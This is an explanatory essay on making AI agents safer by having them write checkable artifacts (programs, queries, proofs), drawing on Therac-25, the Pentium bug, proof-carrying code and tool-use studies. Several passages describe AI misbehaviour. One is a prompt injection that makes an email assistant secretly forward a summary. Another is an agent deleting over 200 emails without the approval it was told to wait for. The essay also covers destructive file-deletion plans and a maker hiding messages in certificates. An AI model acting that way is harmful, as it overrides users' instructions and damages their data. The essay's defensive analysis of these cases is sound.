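# AI models that produce checkable artifacts instead of acting: which safeguards of ordinary software return

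## What makes ordinary software safe, and what changes when a model acts

Large language models learn from very large bodies of text how to produce text in reply to a request. When a company connects such a model to other software, the model becomes an agent whose output can issue a refund, delete a file or send an email. Some designers instead have the model write an artifact, a self-contained object such as an arithmetic expression, a database query, a program or a mathematical proof. An artifact does nothing until something runs it or relies on it, and ordinary software runs or checks it.

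The design draws on the trust people place in calculators, databases and compilers. How much of that trust carries over depends on why people trust those tools.

### Seven sources of safety

People rely on a pocket calculator and a read-only database query for much the same reasons.

- Each has a narrow function. The calculator does arithmetic and the query returns rows. No sequence of keys makes a calculator write a letter.
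- Each has a specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Arithmetic settles what 60 × 0.9 is, and the definition of the query language settles which rows belong in the answer.
- The same input gives the same output. Software that works this way, by fixed rules, is a deterministic tool.
- Engineers can read the parts and test them one by one. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so it covers that input only. A proof is a chain of logical steps from stated assumptions to the conclusion that the program meets its specification on every input.
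- Their authority is small. Authority is the set of effects a running program may have, such as which files it may delete. A calculator can change its own display. A database engine refuses to write during a read-only query, whatever the query contains.
- Neither has aims of its own, so neither looks for unexpected ways to reach a goal.
- Both come with a long record of use, in which people found faults and engineers repaired them.

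Regulators have written parts of this list into rules. For example, the US aviation authority requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). But each source of safety can fail, and two famous cases show how.

### The Therac-25 and the Pentium

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Clinics in the US and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

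In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator who typed fast entered "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The software ran several tasks at once in shared memory. One task had already set the beam from the old entry, while another positioned the radiation machine's turntable from the corrected one. Apparently no check compared the two. The patient was supposed to receive 180 rads, but later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000. The console displayed an underdose. He died five months later, and a second patient at the same centre died after the same sequence of keys.

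The machine's record had looked good. The centre had treated more than 500 patients on it over two years, and some of the code came from older models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the number. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. The hospital's physicist reproduced it after the second accident, but only once he had practised typing quickly enough, because the output depended on the speed of editing, which nobody had thought of as an input.

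The older Therac-20 contained the same bug as the Therac-25. At a training centre in Chicago, it blew fuses whenever new students made unusual edits at the console. Leveson and Turner found that it hurt no one because independent hardware circuits kept the beam from turning on. The hardware limited what the software could do. AECL decided not to duplicate all of those protections in the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of the job.

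Fixing individual bugs was not enough either. An accident at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 came from a different error. A setup routine added one to a one-byte counter on each pass, and a value of zero meant that a position check was unnecessary. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the software skipped the check. A patient due 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000. The US Food and Drug Administration then demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable as well as corrected software.

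Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, not of the software alone. Code that was harmless in one machine killed people in the next. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) writes that nearly all accidents involving software came from flawed requirements, and that the Therac-25 was unusual because coding errors played a part. She gives no tally to support "nearly all", though the claim draws on thirty years of accident investigations. If she is right, a program can meet its specification perfectly and still do harm. So can an artifact that passes its checks, since a check can only compare it with the specification somebody wrote.

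The Pentium division bug is a purer case, because division is a narrow function with an undisputed specification. Intel's processor, released in 1993, computed a quotient one base-four digit at a time. It looked up each digit in a table of 2,048 entries, using the leading bits of the divisor and of the current remainder. If a digit was slightly too large, the next digit could be negative to correct it. But five entries held 0 instead of 2, an error too large for later digits to correct. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, put the rate at one wrong result in 9 billion random double-precision divisions. One of the worst cases was 4195835 divided by 3145727, where the result was wrong by about one part in 16,000.

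Intel estimated that an average user would encounter the Pentium's division error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers and had a competing processor, suggested that it could affect customers every few days. Such estimates depend heavily on which numbers people divide. Pratt ran a program that started with only the number 1 and added, subtracted, multiplied and divided its own results at random, and it got a wrong division every few minutes.

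Testing missed the gap because designers who believe that no calculation can reach a table entry will not write a test for it. Pratt adds that a proof checked only by hand builds false confidence. The cause of the missing entries is still disputed. Intel blamed a script that copied the table. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which is based on the chip's transistor pattern as read under a microscope, traces the gap to a mathematical mistake in the table's upper boundary. That mistake left out sixteen entries, though eleven of the omissions were harmless.

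Determinism made the fault in Intel's chips manageable, though it did not prevent it. Dividing the same two numbers gave the same wrong answer every time, so any owner could confirm the fault at home. An outside engineer worked out the faulty table from the bad results alone, and programmers worked around the fault by rescaling the risky divisions. Intel replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million.

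### What a model lacks when it acts directly

Nearly all of the seven safeguards apply less to a model that answers customers or moves money. Its function covers anything that can be expressed in language. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline had no such policy. Although the chatbot had only answered a question, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline in 2024 to pay him C$812.02, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts.

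A model that acts usually lacks a specification too. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* gives the example of an instruction to resolve customer complaints quickly, which does not specify whether "resolve" means explaining the policy, replacing the item or paying a refund. Engineers also cannot read a model as they read a short program. A large model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, and researchers have found some structure in them but nothing close to a list of rules.

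A model can give different outputs for the same input, even when engineers switch off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. The AI company Thinking Machines examined why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its researchers sent one request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different replies, according to Suiche in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. The service groups requests into batches whose size varies with traffic, and the batch size changes the order of the arithmetic, which changes how the results are rounded. Thinking Machines released code to address this, as Willison (2025) notes, so repeatability depends partly on engineering effort. Engineers would still not know how a repeatable model responds when a customer words the same request differently.

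Whether models have aims of their own is contested, but even a model without them can be unsafe, because it can end up serving a goal its user never set. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) describes an assistant that a user asks to summarise her email. One message contains instructions to forward the summary to an outside address without telling her, and the assistant complies. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in the data it reads as if its user had given them. A calculator doesn't have this weakness, because no number a person types into it works as a command.

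The record of use is short because developers replace models within months, and one model's good conduct is weak evidence of how its successor will behave. Authority is the exception on the list. The systems around the model control it, so a company can restrict it however the model behaves. But those systems have to enforce the restriction. ITWeb observes that telling an agent to respect a spending limit protects little if the payment system lets it spend more.

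More testing, the usual remedy for uncertainty about software, covers very little of a model's behavior. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They scored consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so five successes or five failures score 1, while three successes out of five score 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often more consistent than larger ones. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also altered results, by amounts that varied widely between models. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, though it improved more on structured customer-service tasks than on open-ended research.

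The study's samples are small by the standards of safety engineering. Its customer-service part used 26 tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50. Five runs of each make 130. By a standard statistical rule, *n* independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which here would be 2.3%. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected an email agent to her main inbox after it had behaved well for weeks on a small trial inbox. She told it to do nothing without her approval, and it deleted or archived more than 200 emails. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, a column by an AI vendor's employee, explains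 that the larger inbox had triggered a routine that compresses older text, including her instruction.

Researchers disagree about what measured rates are good for. Rabanser and colleagues define a safety score as 1 − P(violation) × E(severity given a violation), and keep it out of their overall average so that good scores elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster. Leveson distrusts such probabilities for software altogether, because in every accident she studied, somebody had calculated that it could not happen. The rates seem useful for comparing models, but they are a poor basis for giving any model control of a payment system.

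### One refund, three arrangements

Suppose a shop sells headsets at €60. A customer who bought one at a 10% discount returns it and asks for a refund. Under the shop's rules, the refund is the price paid minus €5 for postage, and it must go to the card used for the purchase, once, within 30 days. The correct amount is 60 × 0.9 − 5, or €49.

In the simplest arrangement, the model itself reads the request, looks up the order, decides the amount and instructs the payment service. If it overlooks the discount, €55 leaves the shop's account before anyone sees the mistake. If the payment service is slow to reply and the model tries again, the customer may get the money twice. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in customer-service tasks for both old and new models, although the newest models committed far fewer violations overall.

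Alternatively, the model can write an artifact that a tool runs. If the tool only does the arithmetic, the artifact is the expression 60 × 0.9 − 5, and a calculator will always return 49. This prevents arithmetic errors, but the model can still choose the wrong expression. If it writes 60 − 5, the calculator will just as reliably return 55. The artifact can also be a whole program that looks up the order, computes the amount and pays it. Staff can read the program, keep it and rerun it on test data, which they can't do with a decision that exists only as a completed payment. But the tool will carry out any instruction in the program that is within the authority the shop has granted.

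Meijer sees a second benefit in this "generate then execute" design. The model writes all the steps before any tool opens the customer's messages, so an instruction hidden in a message cannot add a payment. An instruction hidden in the request or in a tool's description still can, because the model reads both before it writes the steps.

Meijer proposes to "generate, verify, then execute". Before anything runs, a deterministic tool called a checker accepts or rejects the artifact against a stated requirement. Java and .NET, two widely used programming platforms, already screen programs in this way for certain basic errors. In the shop, the checker's specification would be the refund rules. It would reject a plan that pays €55, names a different card or refunds the same order again, and the model would have to write another. The shop could rely on that rejection without trusting the model's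 reasoning. The checker can be far smaller than the model, because confirming that a plan obeys a rule is easier than devising the plan.

Some questions can't be answered until the plan runs, such as whether the bank will accept the card or whether an earlier payment that seemed to fail went through after all. Meijer therefore retains monitoring during execution in addition to the check beforehand. Other questions depend on accurate records. If the warehouse has logged a headset that never arrived, a plan that follows every rule will still pay for it. Meijer's article is a proposal with worked examples but no measurements, and he says that nobody has formally measured how writing plans in advance affects an agent's usefulness.

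People still have to choose the rules. If the shop's specification omits the discount, the checker will accept €55. Other omissions can be harder to notice. In one of Meijer's examples, a user asks for two text files to be deleted, and the specification requires only that both be gone afterwards. A plan that deletes every text file in the folder satisfies it. The remedy is a frame condition, the part of a specification that defines what must stay unchanged. For the refund, someone at the shop has to think to write down that no other order, balance or card details may change.

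## What an accepted artifact guarantees, and what it leaves open

The refund checker depends on answers being easier to confirm than to find. When confirming is much easier, people can rely on answers from a source they don't trust. Computer scientists made this argument for ordinary programs long before language models existed, and it applies unchanged to models because no step depends on who wrote the artifact.

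### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone claims that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, the largest whole number that divides both. Two divisions confirm that 18 divides both (252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18), but they don't rule out a larger common divisor. The claimant can rule it out by supplying two more numbers, 4 and −5, because 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18. A reader can follow this without knowing how the claimant found the numbers.

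The pair 4 and −5 is a certificate, extra material supplied with an artifact to make it easy to check. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call an algorithm "certifying" if it produces a certificate with every output, and they know of more than a hundred. One of them tries to colour the points of a network using two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. If it succeeds, the colouring is the certificate. If no such colouring exists, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of links. Colours have to alternate along the loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours.

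It is harder to prove that every network without a two-colouring contains an odd loop. The programmer needs this proof to be sure that a certificate will always exist, but the user can ignore it.

Mehlhorn and Näher, two of the four authors, adopted this approach because of a bug in LEDA, their software library. LEDA included a test of whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The algorithm was well known to be correct, but the programmers had made a mistake in coding it, which took them some days to find. The later version returns either a layout or a piece of the network that cannot be drawn without crossings. That program has 900 lines, and the two checkers for its answers have 130 in total. For another task, pairing off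 as many linked points as possible, the program has 280 lines and the checker has 26.

A certificate of this kind covers one output for one input. The program may still fail on the next input, but that output will come with its own certificate. If the checker rejects the certificate, the user discards the answer and loses only time. However, many problems have no known certificates, and some questions a shop might ask a model, such as whether a reply to a complaint is tactful, can't be stated precisely enough for an answer to be certified.

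### Programs that carry their own proofs

A certificate for a whole program must cover every run, including runs on inputs nobody has seen yet. Necula and Lee (1996) showed how to supply one in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. They studied packet filters, short programs that examine each message arriving from a network and decide whether an application wants it. A filter works fastest inside the operating system, but a faulty or hostile one there could overwrite anything. Their method, proof-carrying code, has four steps.

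1. The designer of the operating system publishes a safety policy. A filter may read only the message and a 16-byte scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. It may jump only forwards, so it always finishes, and it must leave certain processor registers alone.
2. A fixed procedure turns the filter's instructions into one logical formula. It works backwards from the last instruction, and every instruction that reads or writes memory adds the requirement that its address be a permitted one. If the formula is true, the filter obeys the policy.
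3. The filter's author proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code.
4. The operating system computes the formula again from the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula. If it does, the code runs with no further checks.

A smaller example in the same paper shows what such a formula contains. The operating system keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, but may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero. The program reads the tag, skips to the end if the tag is zero, and otherwise adds one to the data word. Its formula states that, whatever memory contains, both reads are permitted, and the write is permitted if the tag is not zero. This follows from the policy. If someone deletes the instruction that tests the tag, the formula states that the write is permitted whatever the tag is, which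 nobody can prove because it doesn't follow from the policy.

Because the operating system recomputes the formula, tampering cannot get an unsafe program accepted. Changing the code usually changes the formula too, so the old proof no longer fits. If someone changes both the code and the proof so that they match again, the new program is also safe. Necula and Lee contrast this with a digital signature, which shows where a program came from but can also be attached to an unsafe program.

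Checking each of four filters, 8 to 47 instructions long, took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds and had to be done only once. The filters then ran about ten times faster than under the usual method, which checked each operation as it happened. After 1,200 messages, a little over a second of traffic on the measured network, one filter had saved more time than its check had taken. Finding the proofs took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking them, and sometimes a person had to supply a missing fact about arithmetic. Programs with loops were harder because each loop needs an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass, and Necula and Lee had to write the invariants by hand.

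In *Proof-Carrying Code*, published the following year, Necula sees this division of labour as the main benefit. Whoever writes the code can use resource-intensive tools or human help, while the recipient needs only a simple checker. He writes that checking a proof is "believed to be" much easier than finding one, and experience supports no stronger claim. Necula and Lee warn that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program, though theirs were about three times as long as the code.

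### Checkers that work without a proof, and checkers small enough to trust

Java's designers faced the same problem in web browsers, which download programs that someone else has already compiled. *4.10 Verification of class Files*, in The Java Virtual Machine Specification, says the browser has to determine whether a file came from a trustworthy compiler or from an adversary. Java does this through bytecode verification, which originally required no certificate. Leroy's *Java bytecode verification* describes how the verifier runs through a program using types in place of values. For an addition, it confirms that the top two items on the program's stack are integers, removes them and puts "integer" in their place. Where two paths through the program meet, it keeps only what holds on both. Later versions of Java ship the results of this analysis with the program as a certificate, which the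 verifier only has to confirm.

A "verified" Java program has passed a short list of checks: its instructions receive data of the right type, it never jumps outside its own code, and it never reads a variable before setting it. Java checks whether the program reaches past the end of an array or opens a file it has no permission for only while the program runs.

A checker is itself a program and can have bugs. Proof assistants, the software in which people write and check formal proofs, limit this danger by design. In Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, large and complicated parts search for proofs, and a small part, the kernel, checks each proof against a fixed set of logical rules. If a bug in the search software produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel, whatever software or AI model produced the proof. Some checkers are very small. One for Metamath,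 a deliberately minimal proof language, takes about 350 lines of Python. Necula and Lee's proof checker took about five pages of C, and they point out that any programmer who distrusts it can write another.

But a small proof checker isn't enough if a large program prepares the formula. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, noted that in one implementation the procedure that turned code into a formula had grown to 23,000 lines. If a bug there produced the wrong formula, the checker would still accept a proof of it. Appel's group removed the procedure. They defined the processor's instructions and "safe" directly in logic, and required a proof that started from those definitions. Their description of a large part of the Sparc processor, which still had to be trusted, took about 1,600 lines. By 2001 they had also written some 30,000 lines of proofs, but nobody had to trust those,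 because a machine checked them.

### The guarantee

These designs all support the same statement:

*If a sound checker accepts artifact A with certificate P for specification S, then A satisfies S relative to the world model, whoever made A.*

A checker is sound if it accepts only when P is a valid proof that A meets S. The world model formally describes the environment in which the artifact will take effect, such as what each processor instruction does or what a "delete" command removes.

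1. The checker is sound and has accepted P. Every line of P is therefore either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the permitted rules.
2. The axioms are true in the world model, and the rules never lead from true statements to a false one. The last line of P is therefore true in the world model.
3. The last line is the formula for A and S, and its truth implies that A satisfies S.

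In symbols, for every A and every P, Check(A, P, S) = accept implies W ⊨ S(A), where W is the world model and ⊨ means "makes true". The guarantee therefore holds whether the artifact comes from a careful engineer, a confused model or an attacker, and it still holds on the thousandth attempt after 999 rejections. A model that keeps trying against a set of tests may eventually pass by luck or by exploiting a gap in the tests, but repeated attempts don't weaken a sound check.

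Necula and Lee proved a theorem of this form. Their world model is an abstract processor in which a forbidden read or write has no next step, so execution stops there. The theorem states that if a program's formula has been proved and the program starts under the conditions the policy guarantees, its execution never stops this way.

Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, seems to be an obstacle to checking programs. It implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program ever pays out more than €49. For any calculation, we could write a program that performs it and then pays €55. This program pays out more than €49 if and only if the calculation finishes, so the tool could also tell which calculations finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure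 can do that for every calculation.

The theorem rules out a tool that gives a correct yes or no for every program. A proof checker has the easier task of determining whether a given text is a valid proof about a given program, which it can do by going through the text line by line. If it accepts the proof, the program satisfies the specification. It refuses if the proof is missing or faulty, even if the program is harmless, so a refusal means only that nobody has shown that the program satisfies the specification.

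Checkers also reject some good programs. If two paths through a Java program reach the same point with different numbers of items on the stack, the standard verifier rejects the program, even though it might run without fault. Coglio, in an article on the same verifier, writes that it would be disappointing if Java rejected code that its own compiler had found safe. Appel's system treats any instruction missing from its description of the processor as illegal, which he says may be inconvenient but is never unsafe. The packet filters had no loops.

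Authors can reduce this problem because they choose what to write. If it is too hard to prove that a program stays within an array's bounds, the author can add a bounds check before each access, which slows the program slightly but makes the proof easy. A model can do the same, and can produce another version within seconds. Refusing an artifact is more serious when doing nothing is harmful. A shop can delay a refund until tomorrow, but a controller that has to keep a machine cool can't wait for a proof and needs a safe fallback.

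### Deleting two files

The whole guarantee is relative to S, and Meijer's example of the two text files shows how much can depend on one missing line. His correction needs a second line.

The tool in the example, delete_file, takes a pattern. The pattern \*.txt matches every file whose name ends in .txt. The tool's stated effect is that afterwards no file matching the pattern exists:

for every file f: if f matches the pattern, then f is not in the file system.

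The task's specification is that neither foo.txt nor bar.txt is in the file system afterwards. Suppose the folder also contains notes.txt and photo.jpg.

The plan that deletes every text file is a single call, delete_file(\*.txt). It passes the check even though it also deletes notes.txt, and Meijer suggests that a model might generate it simply because it is shorter.

A strict checker would reject the careful plan, which deletes foo.txt and then bar.txt in separate calls. Nothing in the tool's description rules out that deleting bar.txt brings foo.txt back. No person would worry about that, but a checker can use only the stated conditions. Under the original specification, the checker therefore accepts the destructive plan and rejects the careful one.

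Meijer adds a frame condition to the tool: files that don't match the pattern stay as they were. The careful plan now verifies, because foo.txt stays deleted during the second call. The \*.txt plan also verifies under the conditions he prints, although Meijer writes that it fails. The tool guarantees that photo.jpg survives, but the task requires only that two files be gone, and \*.txt achieves that. To reject the plan, the task needs its own frame condition: every file other than foo.txt and bar.txt exists afterwards if and only if it existed before. The \*.txt plan violates this condition by deleting notes.txt.

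| Frame condition on | delete \*.txt | delete foo.txt, then bar.txt |
|---|---|---|
| neither | accepted | refused |
| the tool only | accepted | accepted |
| the task only | refused | refused |
| both | refused | accepted |

The condition on the task forbids collateral damage. The condition on the tool is part of the world model, and without it nobody can prove that a careful plan avoids that damage.

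Even with both, the specification covers only whether files exist. If the model also had a tool for editing files, a plan that emptied notes.txt would pass. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem: a description of what an action changes does not establish what stays the same. A sensible approach is to list the permitted changes and forbid all others. An omission from that list makes the checker reject a good plan, which somebody will notice, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden changes lets a bad plan through, and people may notice only once the file is missing. Even then, the rule covers only what the world model describes, so it can't protect backup copies if the world model leaves them out.

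### Choosing among valid artifacts

Many different artifacts usually satisfy the same specification, and the checker doesn't help choose among them. For example, the policy for packet filters sets no condition on the filter's answer, so a filter that discards every packet satisfies it as fully as a useful one.

If nearly all valid artifacts are harmless, an accepted one is very probably harmless when the maker draws at random, but not when the maker searches for harmful ones. As an invented example, suppose that one valid artifact in a million is harmful. A single random draw then carries a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. With the same specification and the same share of harmful artifacts, suppose instead that the maker looks through ten million valid artifacts and prefers the harmful kind. The chance that at least one of them is harmful is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 99.995%. The maker will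 therefore almost certainly submit a harmful artifact, and the checker will correctly accept it because it meets the specification.

Paul Christiano's 2010 post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* raises the general worry that an answer can be correct even if a hostile maker chose everything else about it.

This can matter even when the maker isn't hostile. In Meijer's example, a preference for short plans is enough, because the shortest plan is also the destructive one. Training can have the same effect as a search through ten million candidates, because it makes some kinds of output far more likely than others. An instruction hidden in something the model reads could too. Nobody has measured the share of harmful artifacts for realistic specifications, and it would be of limited use anyway, because it describes random draws and a capable model doesn't draw at random.

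The remedy is to leave the maker fewer choices. Two numbers have only one greatest common divisor, so the maker has no choice about which answer will pass the check. The maker can still choose the certificate, because 15 and −19 prove the same result as 4 and −5, and could use such choices to encode a message. But the user can discard the certificate after the check. The refund leaves almost as little choice, since the rules fix the amount, the card and the number of payments. A thousand-line program leaves far more. Even a detailed specification leaves open how the program is organised, how long it takes to run, what the next programmer will read in its comments and what it does in cases the specification doesn't mention. Keeping authority small helps here, because it limits how much harm the worst valid artifact can do.

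### Where failure can remain

If something goes wrong after a checker has accepted an artifact, the cause lies in the specification, the world model, the trusted base or how people use the result.

Specifications can omit requirements even for textbook tasks. If a specification requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that returns 1, 2, 3 for every input meets it. McConnell and colleagues use sorting to illustrate this, and add the missing requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. They also report that writing checkers exposed such omissions in their own library, including an early specification that left out the assumption that the network had no isolated points. Writing a specification precisely enough for a machine forces people to confront some of their assumptions, but only those that bear on what they write down.

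A world model can be wrong or incomplete even when every proof about it is valid. Suppose a program lists the lowest cost of travelling from a town s to every other town. A checker can confirm the list with three tests: the cost for s is 0; no town's cost is more than a neighbour's cost plus the toll on the road from that neighbour; and for every town except s, the two are equal for at least one neighbour. These tests are sufficient if every road has a toll. Now suppose the road from s to u has a toll of 1, and travel between u and v is free in both directions. A list that gives 0 for all three towns passes every test, because the costs for u and v justify each other, but reaching either town actually costs 1. The checker runs the tests correctly, but they rely on a world model that has no free roads.

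Designers also leave details out of their models on purpose. Necula and Lee's abstract processor omits the cache, timing and interrupts, because these don't affect which addresses a filter reads and because a complete description would be hard to trust. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover how long a filter takes to run or what another program could learn by timing it. A processor comes with a manual that such a description can draw on, but researchers disagree about how fully anyone could describe a hospital ward or a power grid.

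The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a check's result to be reliable. For Java, Appel lists the verifier, the compiler that turns bytecode into machine instructions while the program runs, the garbage collector that reclaims memory, and other parts of the virtual machine. A proof about a program's source code also depends on the compiler, and every proof depends on the processor, which can have faults, as the Pentium did. Small kernels reduce the amount of code that must be trusted but do not eliminate it, and kernels have had faults too. A rare bug in a checker may never affect an honest author, but a maker that tries many artifacts and keeps whichever one passes is in effect searching for that bug.

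Finally, people can use a sound result in ways the check didn't cover. McConnell and colleagues warn that a program could alter its input before the checker sees it. The certificate would then be valid for a problem the user hadn't posed, so the checker should keep its own copy of the input. A filter proved safe under one operating system's policy has no guarantee under another's, much as the Therac-20's code was harmless only with the Therac-20's hardware. The situation can also change after the check. Suppose the careful deletion plan passes its check on Monday, and a colleague saves new work as foo.txt on Tuesday. Running the plan on Wednesday would delete that work and still satisfy the specification.

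## Experiments with calculators, interpreters and database queries

Most of the tools that companies connect to language models run an artifact without checking that it fits the question. A calculator, a program interpreter or a database engine runs anything that follows the rules of its language. Researchers have measured how often such designs still go wrong, and at which step.

### A tool call, step by step

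Suppose the customer with the headset asks how much money she will get back. A language model only produces text, so it can't operate a calculator itself. Ordinary code around the model does that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness.

1. The model reads the question and a description of the calculator.
2. It writes the expression 60 × 0.9 − 5 in an agreed format.
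3. The harness recognises the format, pauses the model and passes the expression to the calculator.
4. The calculator returns 49.
5. The harness adds "49" to the text the model is working from and restarts it.
6. The model writes the reply to the customer.

The calculator and the harness follow fixed rules. Four decisions stay with the model:

- Whether to call the tool. The model can do the sum itself and get it wrong.
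- What to ask. It can leave out the discount, send 60 − 5 and receive a correct 55.
- Whether to believe the result. It can receive 49 and still write €55, because its own reasoning had already arrived at 55.
- What to conclude. It can report the €49 correctly and add that the money will arrive tomorrow, which the calculator never computed.

A model's decision about whether to call a tool matters because models can fail at arithmetic that looks too easy to need one. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 multiply whole numbers without a calculator and reply with only the result. It was right for every pair of numbers up to 126, but for 127 × 82 it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414. Sato notes that a calculator could remove this limit, but a model with access to one may still do small calculations itself or mishandle the result.

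An interpreter has the clearest advantage over a model in running a program. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia et al., 2025) tested how well DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could predict the output of finished programs. The models predicted between 85% and 98% of the outputs correctly. An interpreter scores 100% because its output is the standard of correctness. When the models were given a tool for the cases they had failed through miscalculation, it corrected 58% of those failures.

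### What an interpreter added in 2022, and since

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for "program-aided language models", was among the first papers to have an interpreter do the arithmetic for a language model. The model reads a word problem and writes a short Python program, which the interpreter runs. If Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the program stores the three numbers under descriptive names, multiplies the number of bagels by the price and subtracts the result from her starting money.

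The main test was GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. OpenAI's Codex model solved 65.6% of them when it reasoned in words, a method called chain of thought, and 72.0% when it wrote programs. Google's much larger PaLM-540B solved 56.9% in words. The gap between Codex's two scores widened when Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex then solved 23.1% in words and 61.2% with programs. They compared 25 of the answers in words with the answers to the original problems. In 16 of them the reasoning was nearly identical, so the arithmetic had failed.

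The programs' score also fell by about 11 points, although an interpreter multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones. The remaining errors must lie in the programs, or in problems that the random numbers had made odd. The paper's opening illustration contains an error that no interpreter would catch. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery shop. Reasoning in words, the model computed 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, so an interpreter would also have given 62, but the model should have added the returned loaves to get 74.

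Developers have since moved from showing models a few examples of tool use to training them to use tools. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces this change. In 2023, a model called Toolformer learned from tool calls it had inserted into its own training text. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that lead to good results.

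Models' unaided arithmetic also improved, and a calculator can now lower their accuracy on GSM8K. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini and two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, on GSM8K problems, most of them in versions with distracting or reworded text. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% without a tool and 76.6% with a calculator. The Qwen models lost 33 and 16 points. GPT-4.1-mini lost even more on the original problems, falling from 93.2% to 75.4%, so the distractions didn't cause the drop.

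To find the source of the loss, Zhang and colleagues changed one thing at a time. Making GPT-4.1-mini write in the format of tool calls, with no tool behind it, lowered its score by 4 points. Adding the back-and-forth of tool calls, with a dummy tool that returned nothing useful, lowered it by another 38. Replacing the dummy with a working calculator raised the score by 28 points.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the calculator so that any call returned the correct answer to the whole problem. GPT-4.1-mini still reached only 82.2%, below its score with no tool at all. Even a tool that always returns the right answer can't help if the model doesn't call it or doesn't pass on the result. The size of the loss probably depends on the set-up. Their models sent the tool one calculation at a time over several turns, whereas PAL's model wrote one complete program.

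### Right answers with missing reasons

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected 1,679 competition problems, called PYMATH, for which Python code is useful but not sufficient. In November 2025 they reported that seven models tested on 1,000 of these problems averaged 37.8% accuracy without an interpreter and 43.3% with one.

GPT-5 also judged how the models had reached their answers. It compared each model's solutions with and without the interpreter, counting only problems where the final answer was right.

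| Model | Correct without interpreter | Correct with interpreter | Judge preferred the solution with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 58.6% |

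With an interpreter, the models made fewer algebra and arithmetic errors. But in nearly all of them, the judge found more logical errors, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute the increase to models running a computer search instead of making an argument.

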